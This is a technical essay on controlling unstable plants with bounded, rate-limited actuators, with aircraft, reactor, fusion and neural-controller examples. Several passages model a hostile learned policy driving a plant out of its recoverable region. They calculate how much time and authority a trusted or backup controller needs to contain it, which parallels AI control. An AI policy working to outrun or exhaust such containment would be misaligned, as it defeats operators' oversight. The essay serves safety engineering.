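Most actuators limit both the size of the output, U, and its rate of change, r. With U = 1 and r = 0.2, a rescuer who takes over while the policy is pushing outwards at full strength needs ten steps to fully reverse the output. The plant moves further out during those steps, so the edge of the recoverable region falls from 10 to about 3.5. Without a rate limit, the plant is beyond recovery after 8 steps. If the policy and the rescuer share a rate limiter, this falls to 6 steps, even though the limiter also slows the attack. If the limiter applies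 only to the policy, it rises to 10. A rate limit on an unstable plant can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the rescuer has to go through it.

All of this concerns linear models. A real pendulum that falls over comes to rest at the bottom, and a weak motor can swing it up again by pushing in time with its motion. But a controller that loses control of an aircraft or a reactor seldom gets a second attempt.

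### The X-29

Stein had worked on the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was an extreme case of instability. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so a small upward movement of the nose increased the lift and pushed the nose up further. Designers accept such instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and works against the wings. The X-29's designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speed, but at lower speeds the point where lift acts moves forward, which made the aircraft violently unstable.

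Engineers measure the speed of such a divergence by the *unstable pole*, the rate p in the growth factor e^(pt). For the X-29, p was about 6 radians per second in some conditions, so an uncorrected deviation doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

In the continuous one-state model, a policy that pushes outwards at full strength makes the plant unrecoverable after ln(2)/p seconds, regardless of the clamp's size. For p = 6 that is 0.12 seconds, or about nine updates of the X-29's flight computer. A backup with four times the policy's authority would have 0.27 seconds to take over. These figures assume actuators that respond instantly, so the real margins would be smaller.

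The hardware restricted the controller further. Stein defines the *available bandwidth* as the highest frequency up to which the whole loop of sensors, computers, actuators and airframe responds predictably. The X-29's available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, mainly because the fuselage bent at higher frequencies and the computers sampled too slowly.

He then applies a law due to Hendrik Bode. Feedback that makes a system less sensitive to disturbances at some frequencies makes it more sensitive at others. If |S(ω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, an unstable plant with one such pole obeys

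∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = πp,

with the integral taken over all positive frequencies. For a stable plant the right-hand side is zero. Instability therefore adds a fixed amount of amplification, and the designer can only choose where to put it. With p = 6, good performance up to 3 radians per second and a bandwidth of 40, the smallest possible peak is about e^((6π + 3)/40), or 1.7. Stein gives approximately 1.75.

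The X-29 was too unstable for its available bandwidth to meet the usual military stability margins. Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller and found none, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein suggests that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. The X-29's bandwidth was less than seven times its unstable pole.

Stein also simulated a controller for the X-29 with rate limits on its control surfaces. The aircraft followed small commands but overshot them by about 100%. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum rate. A slight further increase made the aircraft diverge, so a tester who stopped just short of that point would have seen a stable aircraft.

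The real X-29 nevertheless completed 374 test flights without incident. Local stability can be enough if commands stay small and disturbances are not too large, and Stein asks designers to ensure both. Saab's Gripen fighter, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed in testing after its control surfaces reached their limits.

### Chernobyl, and a correction to Stein's account

Stein's most dramatic example is the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. He bases his account on a seminar by Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, but says the control interpretation is his own and very simplified.

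The reactor was unstable at low power. When more of the cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction grew stronger and produced more steam. Stein estimates an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 radians per second from the final rise in power, slower than the X-29's but fast enough to double the power in less than half a second.

In Stein's account, the operators were preparing an electrical test when the power fell to about 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction, until only six to eight remained in the core. The test then cut the steam supply to a turbine, and the amount of steam in the reactor began to rise. The automatic controller inserted all three of its available banks of rods at maximum rate, but this was, in his words, "too little control authority, applied too slowly", and the power rose to an estimated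 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which an international advisory group revised its earlier findings, supports much of this. It confirms that the reactor was unstable and reports that the emergency rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully, because the water in their narrow channels slowed them. At Stein's estimated growth rate, that is enough time for about 40 doublings.

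But the sequence of events was probably different. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published with its own, found no rise in power during the test before an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and concluded that pressing it set off the accident. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there were 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so the shutdown at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. The advisory group says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but regards the insertion of the rods as probably decisive.

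Stein also says that operating policy forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed at the time. He believes that the automatic shutdown circuits would have saved the reactor if the operators had left them on. According to the IAEA, however, one of these circuits, which shut the reactor down on loss of the turbines, might well have destroyed it slightly earlier, since it would have inserted the same rods.

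In the corrected account, the operators still lost control authority, but in a way that a model with a constant U does not capture. A rod just outside the core does little in the first part of its travel, so the available correction depended on where the rods already were. The operators withdrew rods to keep the power up, and in doing so used up their means of reducing it. The same rods served for routine control and emergency shutdown, and the advisory group criticised the design for letting these purposes conflict.

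### What bounded inputs can stabilise

A controller with bounded actions can bring a linear plant back from every starting state, which is called *global* stabilisation, only if two conditions hold. The controller must be able to influence every motion that does not die out by itself, and no eigenvalue may have a magnitude above 1 (in continuous time, none may have a positive real part). In the early 1990s Eduardo Sontag, Héctor Sussmann and Yudi Yang proved that some bounded control law achieves global stabilisation whenever both conditions hold.

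The borderline case, with eigenvalues of magnitude exactly 1, includes a satellite that drifts at constant speed. Any thruster, however weak, can eventually stop it. But suppose the plant is a chain of three or more integrators, in which each variable is the accumulated total of the one before. Then the obvious design, a linear control law with a clamp on its output, can't work from every starting state. Andrew Teel solved this by nesting several clamps inside one another.

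Zongli Lin and Ali Saberi showed that a simpler, linear law is enough for *semi-global* stabilisation. The designer chooses a bounded set of starting states, however large, and sets the gain low enough that the controller brings the plant back from every state in the set without saturating. A larger set requires a lower gain, meaning a gentler response to each deviation, so the plant returns more slowly.

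Neither result helps with an unstable plant. Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988), in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*, note that such a plant can only be locally stable and that some commands and disturbances will always destabilise it. Low gain is also a poor choice because it makes unstable plants sensitive, as Braslavsky and Middleton warn in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*. In the example with a = 1.1, the law u = -gx needs a gain g above 0.1 to stabilise the plant at all. With g = 0.11, a steady disturbance of a tenth of U pushes the plant past the point where it can recover, while with g = 0.5 the same disturbance moves it by only a quarter of U.

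Random disturbances are worse if they have no largest possible value, as in the normal distribution that engineers often assume. At every step there is then some chance of a push that moves the unstable plant too far to recover, so under any bounded controller it will eventually run away with probability 1. If typical pushes are small compared with U, the logarithm of the average time until this happens grows roughly with U², so halving the clamp cuts that time by far more than half. A plant with a = 1 is safer, because a bounded correction can always pull it back on average and keep the typical deviation finite.

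### Certified regions for neural controllers

Training cannot enlarge the recoverable set, but a well-trained controller can use more of it. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which that controller brings the plant back, so it always lies within the recoverable set. To certify part of this region, researchers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that is zero at the operating point, positive elsewhere, and falls as the plant moves, like the height of a marble rolling down into a bowl. If V falls at every state where it is below some level, a plant that starts below that level cannot rise past it.

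*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) applies the idea to a plant whose input is clamped to ±1 and which has an unstable variable that follows x₂(k+1) = 1.05x₂(k) + 0.1u(k). No controller can bring x₂ back to zero once |x₂| reaches 2. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons each, plus two neurons that clamp its output, and it learned from 62,500 examples to imitate a controller that plans ahead. An algorithm enlarged the certified region over seven rounds. The final region was smaller than the one in which the planning controller could find a plan, but included some states outside it.

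In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers whose final layer keeps the output between -c and c, and compared strong and weak actuators. As the theory predicts, the certified region was smaller with weaker actuators. Its average size fell from 2,947 with high torque to 1,169 with low torque on an inverted pendulum, and from 122 to 74 on a path-following task.

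One of the older methods in the same comparison gave the opposite result for the pendulum, with a certified region of size 71 at high torque and 217 at low torque. A strong motor can do everything a weak one can, so this difference reflects the method more than the pendulum. A certified region is a lower bound and may be very loose. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) kept a pendulum controller and its Lyapunov-type function unchanged, checked them with a newer verification tool, and obtained a region 51 times as large. Retraining both together raised the factor to 78.

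Proofs become much harder as the number of state variables grows. Li and colleagues verified their two-variable systems in about four seconds each, but verifying a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables, took 21 hours. For systems with six variables, they relied mainly on a search for counterexamples. For a quadrotor with twelve, they simulated more than a million trajectories, all of which converged, but this is not a proof. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) presents a method that can extend a certified region beyond the training area without retraining, but leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

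Building the clamp into the network, as Li and colleagues do, also makes the proof easier. According to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a separate condition on the output would make verification much harder, and a penalty for breaking the limit would shift the focus of training away from stability.

A certified region applies only to one set of trained weights, unlike the guarantee for a plant that settles by itself. If someone retrains the network or an attacker replaces its output, the proof no longer holds, and the clamp alone cannot keep an unstable plant safe.

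### Staying away from the edge and strengthening the rescuer

One way engineers operate unstable plants is to keep some control authority in reserve. Kapasouris and colleagues put a component in front of the controller that slows down large commands so that they never use more than a set share of the actuator's range, which leaves the rest for disturbances. The designer calculates the largest correction that the expected disturbances could require and leaves the remaining range for commands. If nothing remains, some expected disturbance can saturate the actuator even when there is no command. The limit applies to commands, so it doesn't weaken the corrections for disturbances.

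The DIII-D tokamak, an experimental fusion device in San Diego, has a similar problem. Its magnetic coils hold a hot plasma whose vertical position is unstable. In *Plasma vertical stabilization with actuation constraints in the DIII-D tokamak*, Schuster, Walker and colleagues (2005) modelled the system with about 50 state variables. Only one is unstable, so the recoverable set is an interval for that variable. They calculated each end of the interval by taking the strongest available correction, subtracting the push from other coils and dividing by the growth rate, which is another form of the formula 10(U - d).

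Well inside the interval, the normal controller runs undisturbed. Closer to the edge, a stabilising law gradually takes over, and it applies the full available voltage before the plasma reaches the edge. A separate watchdog restricts the coils that shape the plasma, because a sudden demand from them could move the edge past the plasma's current state. The system must estimate the unstable variable because nobody can measure it directly, so the designers start the takeover earlier to allow for errors. Schuster and colleagues found the scheme very effective in simulations.

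A controller that takes over must use the full correction the clamp allows. Braslavsky and Middleton propose using an ordinary linear controller near the operating point and switching to the fastest possible return farther out. This combination achieves the largest region of attraction possible under the clamp.

Giving the rescuer more authority leaves more time to switch to it. In the example with a = 1.1, suppose an alarm sounds when the deviation first exceeds 5U. A hostile policy triggers it at step 5. A rescuer with the same limit as the policy can still recover the system after a delay of up to two steps, and one with four times the limit can do so after up to eleven.

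A trusted controller that acts at every step needs a much smaller strength advantage over the policy. If the policy can add at most U to the plant's input and the trusted controller always applies -1.1x, the trusted controller cancels the plant's own motion. The next deviation is then just the policy's latest push, which never exceeds U, so the largest correction needed is 1.1U. An always-active controller that is 10% stronger than the policy can therefore contain it indefinitely, whereas an inactive one with four times the policy's strength must start acting within 16 steps. This calculation assumes an exact measurement of x, no delay and no other disturbance. A disturbance of up to d raises the required strength to 1.1(U + d).

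The changes to Chernobyl-type reactors follow the same logic. The IAEA reports that operators must keep power at or above 700 megawatts during steady running, which keeps the plant away from its unstable region. Engineers cut the insertion time of the existing control rods from 18 to 12 seconds and redesigned them to remove the water columns beneath them. They also added 24 emergency rods that act within 2.5 seconds and can counter a complete loss of cooling water.

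A stronger rescuer is also more dangerous if it fails, because the policy cannot overcome a rescuer that has four times its authority and pushes the wrong way. The crew cannot switch everything off either, because in an unstable aircraft, as Stein puts it, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". The X-29 therefore carried three digital control channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third, and three analogue backups with much simpler control laws in case all the digital channels shared the same design error.

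## How a rate limit adds delay to a feedback loop

A rate limit can also cause trouble when the plant is far from the edge of its recoverable set, because a rate-limited output lags behind the controller's request. A correction that arrives late enough pushes the plant in the direction it is already moving, so a controller that normally damps an oscillation starts to drive it. The lag grows with the size and speed of the request, so tests that use only small, slow requests don't reveal it.

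### A sine wave through the limiter

Suppose the request oscillates as A sin(wt), where A is its amplitude and w is its frequency in radians per second (six radians per second is about one full cycle per second). The request changes at a rate of at most Aw, so a limiter with maximum rate R has no effect as long as Aw is at most R.

*Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* (Marino and Sodja, 2026) works out how the output changes as Aw rises. Up to 1.38R, the output falls behind on the steep parts of the wave but catches up before the next peak, so it still reaches the full amplitude. Between 1.38R and 1.86R, it doesn't catch up in time and loses some amplitude. Above 1.86R, it always moves at its maximum rate, first up and then down, which turns the sine wave into a triangle wave.

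The lag of the triangle wave follows from simple geometry. The output climbs at rate R for half a cycle, which lasts π/w seconds, so it rises by πR/w in total and peaks at half of that, πR/(2w). It continues to climb for as long as the request is above it, even after the request has started to fall, and it turns round only when the two meet. If they meet at an angle φ after the peak of the request, the request has by then fallen to A cos φ. Setting the two equal gives

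A cos φ = πR/(2w), so φ = arccos(πR/(2Aw)).

This φ is the phase lag. The gain is the ratio of output size to request size. Engineers usually calculate it from only the sine wave at frequency w in the triangle wave, since most plants smooth out the faster components. That sine wave's amplitude is 8/π² times the triangle's peak, so the gain is 4R/(πAw). Klyde (2022) derives both formulas for aircraft control surfaces in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*.

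Take a request of 10 degrees at 6 radians per second and a limit of 20 degrees per second. The steepest part of the request is 60 degrees per second, three times the limit. The lag is then arccos(0.52), or about 58 degrees, which is a delay of 0.17 seconds at this frequency, and the gain is about 0.42. Other amplitudes give:

| Requested amplitude | Phase lag | Gain | Peak of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
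| 3° | 0° | 1 | 3.0° |
| 7° | 42° | 0.61 | 5.2° |
| 10° | 58° | 0.42 | 5.2° |
| 20° | 75° | 0.21 | 5.2° |
| 40° | 82° | 0.11 | 5.2° |

Requests of 7 and 40 degrees produce outputs of the same size, but the output for the larger request comes later. The limiter alone never adds more than 90 degrees of phase lag. A real actuator adds more lag, and Marino and Sodja show that a limit on its acceleration distorts the output further.

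### Margins that disappear when the commands are large

A loop's *phase margin* is the extra lag it can tolerate, at the frequency where its gain is 1, before it begins to oscillate on its own. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives a typical margin of 45 degrees for modern unstable fighters such as Saab's Gripen. By the formula above, a rate limiter adds 45 degrees of lag once Aw reaches about 2.2R, and the 58 degrees in the example is well over this margin.

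This comparison does not quite prove that the loop would oscillate, because the limiter also lowers the gain. Lower gain usually helps a stable aircraft, since a weaker correction does less damage when it comes late. But an unstable aircraft needs a minimum gain to stay under control. In the earlier example with a = 1.1, the law u = -gx stabilizes the system only if g is above 0.1. If g is 0.2 and the limiter passes only 0.42 of each request, the effective gain is about 0.085, which is too low even without any lag. The lag and the lower gain therefore both harm unstable aircraft, which most need fast corrections.

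Below the onset of limiting, the limiter passes every request unchanged, so linear analysis is accurate. Any test with small, slow commands therefore shows the full 45 degrees, but commands in an emergency are large and fast. Official requirements did not cover this problem for a long time. According to *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory Volume I* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995), the US military standard for flying qualities did not address actuator rate limits.

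The classic case is the X-15 rocket plane, which had a severe pitching oscillation just before landing on its first flight in 1959, although Klyde notes that linear measures predicted good handling. In *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021) analysed a model of the aircraft with a rate limit of 15 degrees per second. They represented the pilot by a single gain, the ratio of his correction to the pitch error he sees, which is 1 in normal flying.

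The model is stable up to a gain of 7.1 without the rate limit, but with it a lasting oscillation becomes possible from a gain of 2.4. Between those values, the rate-limited model still settles after a small disturbance, but a large one starts an oscillation that does not die out. Nguyen and colleagues show both outcomes in a single simulated flight at a gain of 2.41. In another run, they slowly reduced the gain during an oscillation, which stopped only when the gain fell below 2.4. The simple formulas for lag and gain, applied to the same airframe model without the actuator's own lag, give a similar threshold of about 2.5.

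A faster actuator does not raise this threshold. If R doubles, an oscillation twice as large also satisfies the equations, so the dangerous range of gains is unchanged. The aircraft needs a larger disturbance to start oscillating, but then oscillates more violently. Nguyen and colleagues add that the disturbance needed may eventually be too large to occur in practice, so a fast actuator still has some value.

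### How stronger corrections feed the oscillation

Engineers call an unintended oscillation of this type a *pilot-induced oscillation*. Under Klyde's definition, the pilot's inputs must be about 180 degrees out of phase with the aircraft's motion, and the oscillation must be large enough to disturb the task. The oscillation is mostly a property of the control system, so it is unfortunate that the name seems to suggest pilot error.

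The table above shows how such an oscillation can grow. A pilot who sees the nose respond too little pulls harder. Once the control surface is moving at its maximum rate, pulling twice as hard increases the lag but not the deflection. The response comes later, the error grows, and the pilot pulls harder still. A learned policy can do the same, because almost any useful policy requests a larger correction for a larger error.

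The Gripen prototype crashed in this way in 1989, on its sixth flight. The pilot was on final approach in turbulence and found the aircraft too unresponsive, so he moved the stick quickly back and forth. The control surfaces reached their rate limits, and the oscillation grew until the aircraft hit the ground. The official investigation blamed the control system, which large commands could drive into rate limiting.

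A second Gripen crashed at an airshow in 1993. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the Gripen's crashes to rate saturation of its elevons, the surfaces on the trailing edge of the wing, under intense demands for both pitch and roll. The elevons control both motions, so a roll command uses some of the rate the aircraft needs to stabilise its pitch.

In 1992, between the two Gripen accidents, a prototype of the American YF-22 fighter began pitching up and down during a low pass over Edwards Air Force Base. It struck the runway and was heavily damaged. The test pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, said afterwards, "I thought something had broken". Recordings that Klyde reproduces show that the aircraft's pitch lagged the stick by about 180 degrees when the oscillation began, and by more at the end.

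*Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), from NATO's aerospace research advisory group, AGARD, describes Morgenfeld's reaction as typical. Pilots in such an oscillation often do not recognise it and feel disconnected from the aircraft. An operator who believes that a part has failed is unlikely to make smaller corrections, the response that would help most in a stable aircraft.

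AGARD also reports that engineers had identified the Gripen's problem before its flight trials but the programme did not respond in time, and that every catastrophic case its speakers reviewed involved rate limiting. That does not mean rate limiting usually ends in disaster. Klyde points out that severe limiting can occur without any oscillation, and that an oscillation with another cause can lead to limiting. In that case, limiting makes an existing problem worse.

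Simulators do not reliably find the problem either. Hess and Snell (1997) observe in *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators* that the Space Shuttle had a serious oscillation during its early landing tests, although probably no aircraft had undergone more simulator testing. Nguyen and colleagues found a possible reason in a model of the Shuttle with a time delay of 0.4 seconds. When the pilot's command swings by 15 degrees at a frequency between about 1.2 and 1.6 radians per second, the aircraft can respond in either of two steady ways, which differ in phase by almost 180 degrees. A disturbance can switch the aircraft from one to the other. To find this in a simulator, a test team would have to apply the right disturbance at the right moment.

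### Predicting the onset

Holger Duda's *open-loop onset point* criterion uses mostly linear calculations to estimate whether the start of rate limiting will set off such a jump. The engineer chooses a pilot gain and a command amplitude, then finds the lowest frequency at which that command drives the control surface to its rate limit. The open loop is the path from the pilot's error signal to the aircraft's motion. The engineer plots its gain and phase at that frequency as a point on a chart, where a point on one side of a fixed boundary indicates a risk of oscillation.

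The position of the onset point matters because a loop oscillates when its gain is 1 and its lag is 180 degrees. Limiting adds lag and reduces gain. If the gain is above 1 when limiting begins, these changes can together bring the loop to that condition. If the gain is already well below 1, reducing it moves the loop further from oscillation.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the criterion to the X-15 with a pilot gain of 1.5 and commands of 2 degrees. With a rate limit of 22.5 degrees per second, the onset point was well clear of the boundary. At 15 degrees per second, the onset point was almost on the boundary. Using a more detailed calculation, they then found a sudden jump in lag just above that onset frequency. They also found a second onset point at 2.71 radians per second, slightly below the first at 2.90, and it was on the wrong side of the boundary. The aircraft reaches this second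 point only after a large enough disturbance.

The criterion flagged a gain of 1.5, which the earlier analysis had not flagged because it is below the threshold of 2.4 for a lasting oscillation. But Duda's standard procedure missed the second onset point, and its result depends on the assumed amplitude. An analysis that assumes commands of 2 degrees is of little use for predicting what happens when a frightened pilot commands 15 degrees.

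### Recovering the lost phase

Much of the lag arises because an ordinary limiter's output keeps moving in the old direction after the request reverses, until the two meet. A limiter that reversed as soon as the request did would respond much sooner. Saab developed such a method, called *phase compensation*, for the Gripen. Software rate limiters in front of the aircraft's hydraulic actuators keep the actuators from reaching their own limits, and Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson added a feedback path around the software limiter to compensate for its lag. They report much better stability margins and a lower tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation.

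Hess and Snell's more direct limiter calculates the request's rate of change, caps that rate, and adds up the capped changes to form the output. The output therefore reverses whenever the request reverses. In a simulated loop with a command of 3 radians per second, both limiters were saturated almost all the time. The ordinary limiter added 0.55 seconds of effective delay, and the new one added 0.12 seconds.

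The drawback is that the output no longer returns to the requested value after limiting, because the changes the limiter skipped are lost. If the request jumps by 10 and the limiter passes only 4 before the request levels off, the output remains 6 too low. Hess and Snell correct this error with an extra integrator in the controller, which slightly reduces the stability margins in normal operation. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that some practical designs can recover a large share of the lost phase with only a small temporary offset after rapid reversals.

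*A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) proposes leaving the compensation inactive during normal operation, when commands are small. This matters most for large aircraft, where faster actuators would make the hydraulic system too heavy and expensive.

Compensation cannot make the control surface move faster. Even with no lag, the triangle wave in the first example would still peak at 5.2 degrees, with a gain of 0.42, so an unstable aircraft that needs more than this would still be in danger.

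Another remedy is to reduce the command itself. Klyde developed a system that compares the control surface's actual position with the position it would have without distortion. When the gap exceeds a set threshold, the system makes the stick harder to move and scales down the pilot's commands. NASA and industry test pilots flew it on a Learjet that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and it significantly reduced losses of control. Pilots can feel from the stick force that the surface is already moving as fast as it can, which they would not otherwise know.

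### Policies that never met the limiter in training

A learned policy usually lacks that information too. If engineers train a policy without a rate limiter and add one afterwards, they change the plant that the policy controls. The limiter stores its last output, and what happens next depends on that output as well as on the original state.

Take the unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) again, and suppose that training produced the policy u = -1.1x. Without a limiter this policy is perfect, since it returns the plant to zero in one step from any starting point. Now add a limiter that lets the output change by at most 0.2 per step, and start with the output at zero:

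| Starting deviation | What happens with the limiter |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | returns to zero in one step |
| 2 | swings to -1.5, then to 1.0, and settles |
| 3 | swings to -3.9, then to 6.5, and eventually runs away |
| 5 | swings to -14.6 and then runs away |

A good controller under the same limiter could recover the plant from any starting deviation below 22. This policy fails from a starting deviation of 3 because it keeps requesting a stronger correction until the deviation is almost gone, and the limiter then takes many steps to remove that correction. In the run that starts at 5, the plant is already beyond recovery on its way back from -14.6, before it reaches zero. An acceptance test with deviations below 0.18 would have shown no difference from training.

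The obvious remedy is to train with the limiter in place and give the policy the last applied output as an extra observation. The policy can then learn to start reducing a correction early. The same remedy applies to a low-pass filter, which engineers often add to smooth a jittery policy, because a filter also has memory and adds lag. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) cites earlier quadrotor research in which adding a filter to a policy after training caused oscillations that did not die out.

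### Penalties on change

A designer can penalise large changes between successive actions during training instead of limiting the rate. The training objective then includes a term such as λ(u(k) - u(k-1))², where the weight λ sets how much smoothness matters relative to accuracy. Li and van Kampen tested a version of this on a simulated air vehicle that had to follow a changing angle of attack, the angle between its body and the airflow. One small neural network chose a pitch rate, and a second chose the control-surface deflection to achieve it. Both networks learned during flight.

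Without a penalty, the networks learned to switch abruptly between their extreme outputs, which also slowed further learning. Li and van Kampen then added a penalty whose weight rose whenever the predicted change in the command exceeded a threshold of 0.01 degrees per step, and fell when the change was smaller. They compared three speeds of adjustment for the second network's weight, and in one case also put a low-pass filter between the two networks during training. To test tracking, they froze the trained networks and varied the vehicle's aerodynamics by up to 30%:

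| Training | Average change in surface command per step | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.281° | – |
| Penalty, slowest adjustment | 0.598° | 0.147° |
| Penalty, slowest adjustment, with filter | 0.0024° | 0.077° |
| Penalty, middle adjustment | 0.0022° | 0.277° |
| Penalty, fastest adjustment | 0.0024° | 0.047° |

The best setting made the commands more than a hundred times smoother than those of the policy without a penalty, and it had the lowest tracking error in the test. The filter also worked well when it was present from the start of training, although its lag still caused some oscillation.

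The smoothest policy had the largest tracking error, almost six times that of the best one, because its penalty weight kept growing until the second network reacted too slowly. With the slowest adjustment, the penalty was worse than no penalty. The command changed by an average of 0.598 degrees per step, almost the actuator's limit of 0.6. The slowest and fastest adjustment speeds differed by only about 2%. Li and van Kampen acknowledge this sensitivity, which suggests that the ranking may not carry over to another vehicle.

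The penalty does not enforce its threshold, although the method's name includes the word "constrained". Li and van Kampen say that it cannot ensure that the policy always meets the smoothness requirement, and the commands still exceeded the threshold in short peaks after training. The actual movements of the vehicle and its control surface stayed within the thresholds in the smoother runs, but that result covers only those simulations. A penalty influences what the policy tends to do in situations that occur during training. It does not bound the output in situations absent from training, or when a fault or an attacker replaces the output.

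An enforced limit holds in all of these cases, and designers can apply it from the start of training, as Liao and colleagues did for robot joints. It works well with a penalty that keeps ordinary requests smooth enough for Aw to stay below R. The limiter then provides the bound but seldom acts or adds lag. The limit must still allow the fastest correction the plant will ever need. If that correction is a swing of 10 degrees at 6 radians per second, R must be at least 60 degrees per second, rather than 20, to avoid lag, and a faulty policy could then also move the surface three times as fast.

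## Windup in controllers and in training

A rate limiter delays a controller's output partly because it stores its last value. Many controllers also store a quantity internally, and then even a plain clamp can cause a long delay. While the output is at its limit, the stored quantity keeps growing, and the output cannot change until that quantity has shrunk enough. Engineers call this *windup*. It can occur in a learned policy that has some form of memory, and a related problem can arise during training even without memory.

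### The integral term

The proportional-integral (PI) controller, which is very common in industry, adds two terms. If e is the error, meaning the target minus the measured value, the requested output is

v = Kp e + I, with dI/dt = Ki e.

The proportional term responds to the present error, and the integral term, I, is a running total of past errors. The proportional term is zero when the error is zero, so a heater that needs half power to hold a room at 21 °C would always settle below 21 °C if it relied on that term alone. The integral term fixes this because it keeps growing until the error is gone.

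Suppose Kp is 1, Ki is 0.1 per second, and a clamp keeps the output between -1 and 1. The target jumps, and the error stays at 5 for 20 seconds because the plant responds slowly. The integral term grows by 0.5 per second and reaches 10, so the controller computes an output of 15, but the clamp limits it to 1. Then the plant passes the target and the error becomes -1. The output should now be negative, but before clamping it is still -1 + 10 = 9. The integral term falls by only 0.1 per second, so the clamped output stays at 1 for another 80 seconds and turns negative only after 90.

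In a real plant the error would not stay at -1, because full output would carry the plant further past the target. The larger error would unwind the integral term sooner, but the overshoot would also be larger.

Windup is the most frequently documented fault of integral action in buildings, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026). The review simulates a heating controller that stays active while the heating is off from 22:00 to 06:00. Its gain is 0.75 per degree, and its integral time, Kp/Ki, is 24 minutes. If the room were 3 degrees too cold on average, the integral term would reach 45 by morning, although the valve is fully open at 1. If the room then stayed one degree too warm, the controller would take about 23 hours to start closing the valve. The preferred remedy is to switch off the controller together with the heating.

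### Anti-windup

That remedy works only if somebody can predict the saturation. Engineers have more general methods, and the problem was already familiar when Åström and Rundqwist presented *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (1989). *Conditional integration* stops adding to I while the output is saturated. *Back-calculation* keeps adding but also feeds back the difference between the applied and the requested output:

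dI/dt = Ki e + (u_applied - u_requested)/T.

When the output is within its limits, the difference is zero and the controller behaves as usual. When the request is too large, the difference is negative and pulls I down. The *tracking time constant* T sets how quickly this happens. In the example above, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | I after 20 s | Request just after the error reverses | Output turns negative |
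|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | after 90 s |
| Conditional integration | 0 | -1 | at once |
| Back-calculation, T = 10 s | 0.9 | -0.1 | at once |
| Back-calculation, T = 1 s | -3.5 | -4.5 | at once |

The setting in the last row overcorrects, although it looks like the strongest protection. Suppose that after 20 seconds the error falls from 5 to 2 instead of reversing. The plant is still below its target, but the request is 2 - 3.5 = -1.5, so the controller pushes the plant away from the target for about six seconds. With T = 10, it would correctly keep pushing at full strength.

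A common rule sets T equal to the integral time, which is 10 seconds here. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, argue that such rules often perform poorly because the best T depends on how far the request exceeds the limit, how aggressive the controller is and the kind of disturbance. A method that works well after a change of target can do badly against a disturbance. They derived tuning formulas that account for these factors, and in their simulations the formulas clearly outperformed the usual rules, particularly against disturbances.

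In the cruise control example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2010), a PI controller holds a car at 90 km/h until the road climbs at 4.85 degrees for 20 seconds. By the lecture's figures, holding that speed on the slope takes 95% of full throttle, and the controller briefly commands more than 100% to regain the speed it has lost. Without protection, the integral term keeps growing and the car later overshoots its target speed. Back-calculation, an anti-windup method, prevents the overshoot.

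On slopes steeper than about 5.2 degrees, however, the same engine cannot hold 90 km/h in fifth gear. Anti-windup lets the throttle respond promptly once the hill is over, but it doesn't make the engine stronger. Likewise, in the first 20 seconds of the PI example, the output is 1 under every method in the table. Anti-windup therefore can't rescue an unstable plant that has already left its recoverable set, because the actuator lacks the control authority to bring it back.

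### Windup without an integral term

An integral term is the simplest kind of memory that can wind up. Sarhadi (2026), in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, describes windup more generally as an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal state during saturation. This can affect any stored quantity that depends on past requests, such as the state of a filter or of a component that predicts the plant's response.

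Sarhadi simulated the heading control of a small underwater vehicle whose rudder could turn at most 20 degrees and move at up to 30 degrees per second. In a test with several abrupt heading changes, every controller without windup protection became unstable. Sarhadi then fed back the difference between the requested and actual rudder angles, which accounts for both limits and adds only one number to tune. With this change, two simple controllers followed the target about as well as a much more complex controller that plans ahead using a model that includes the limits. The complex controller moved the rudder less and tolerated longer delays.

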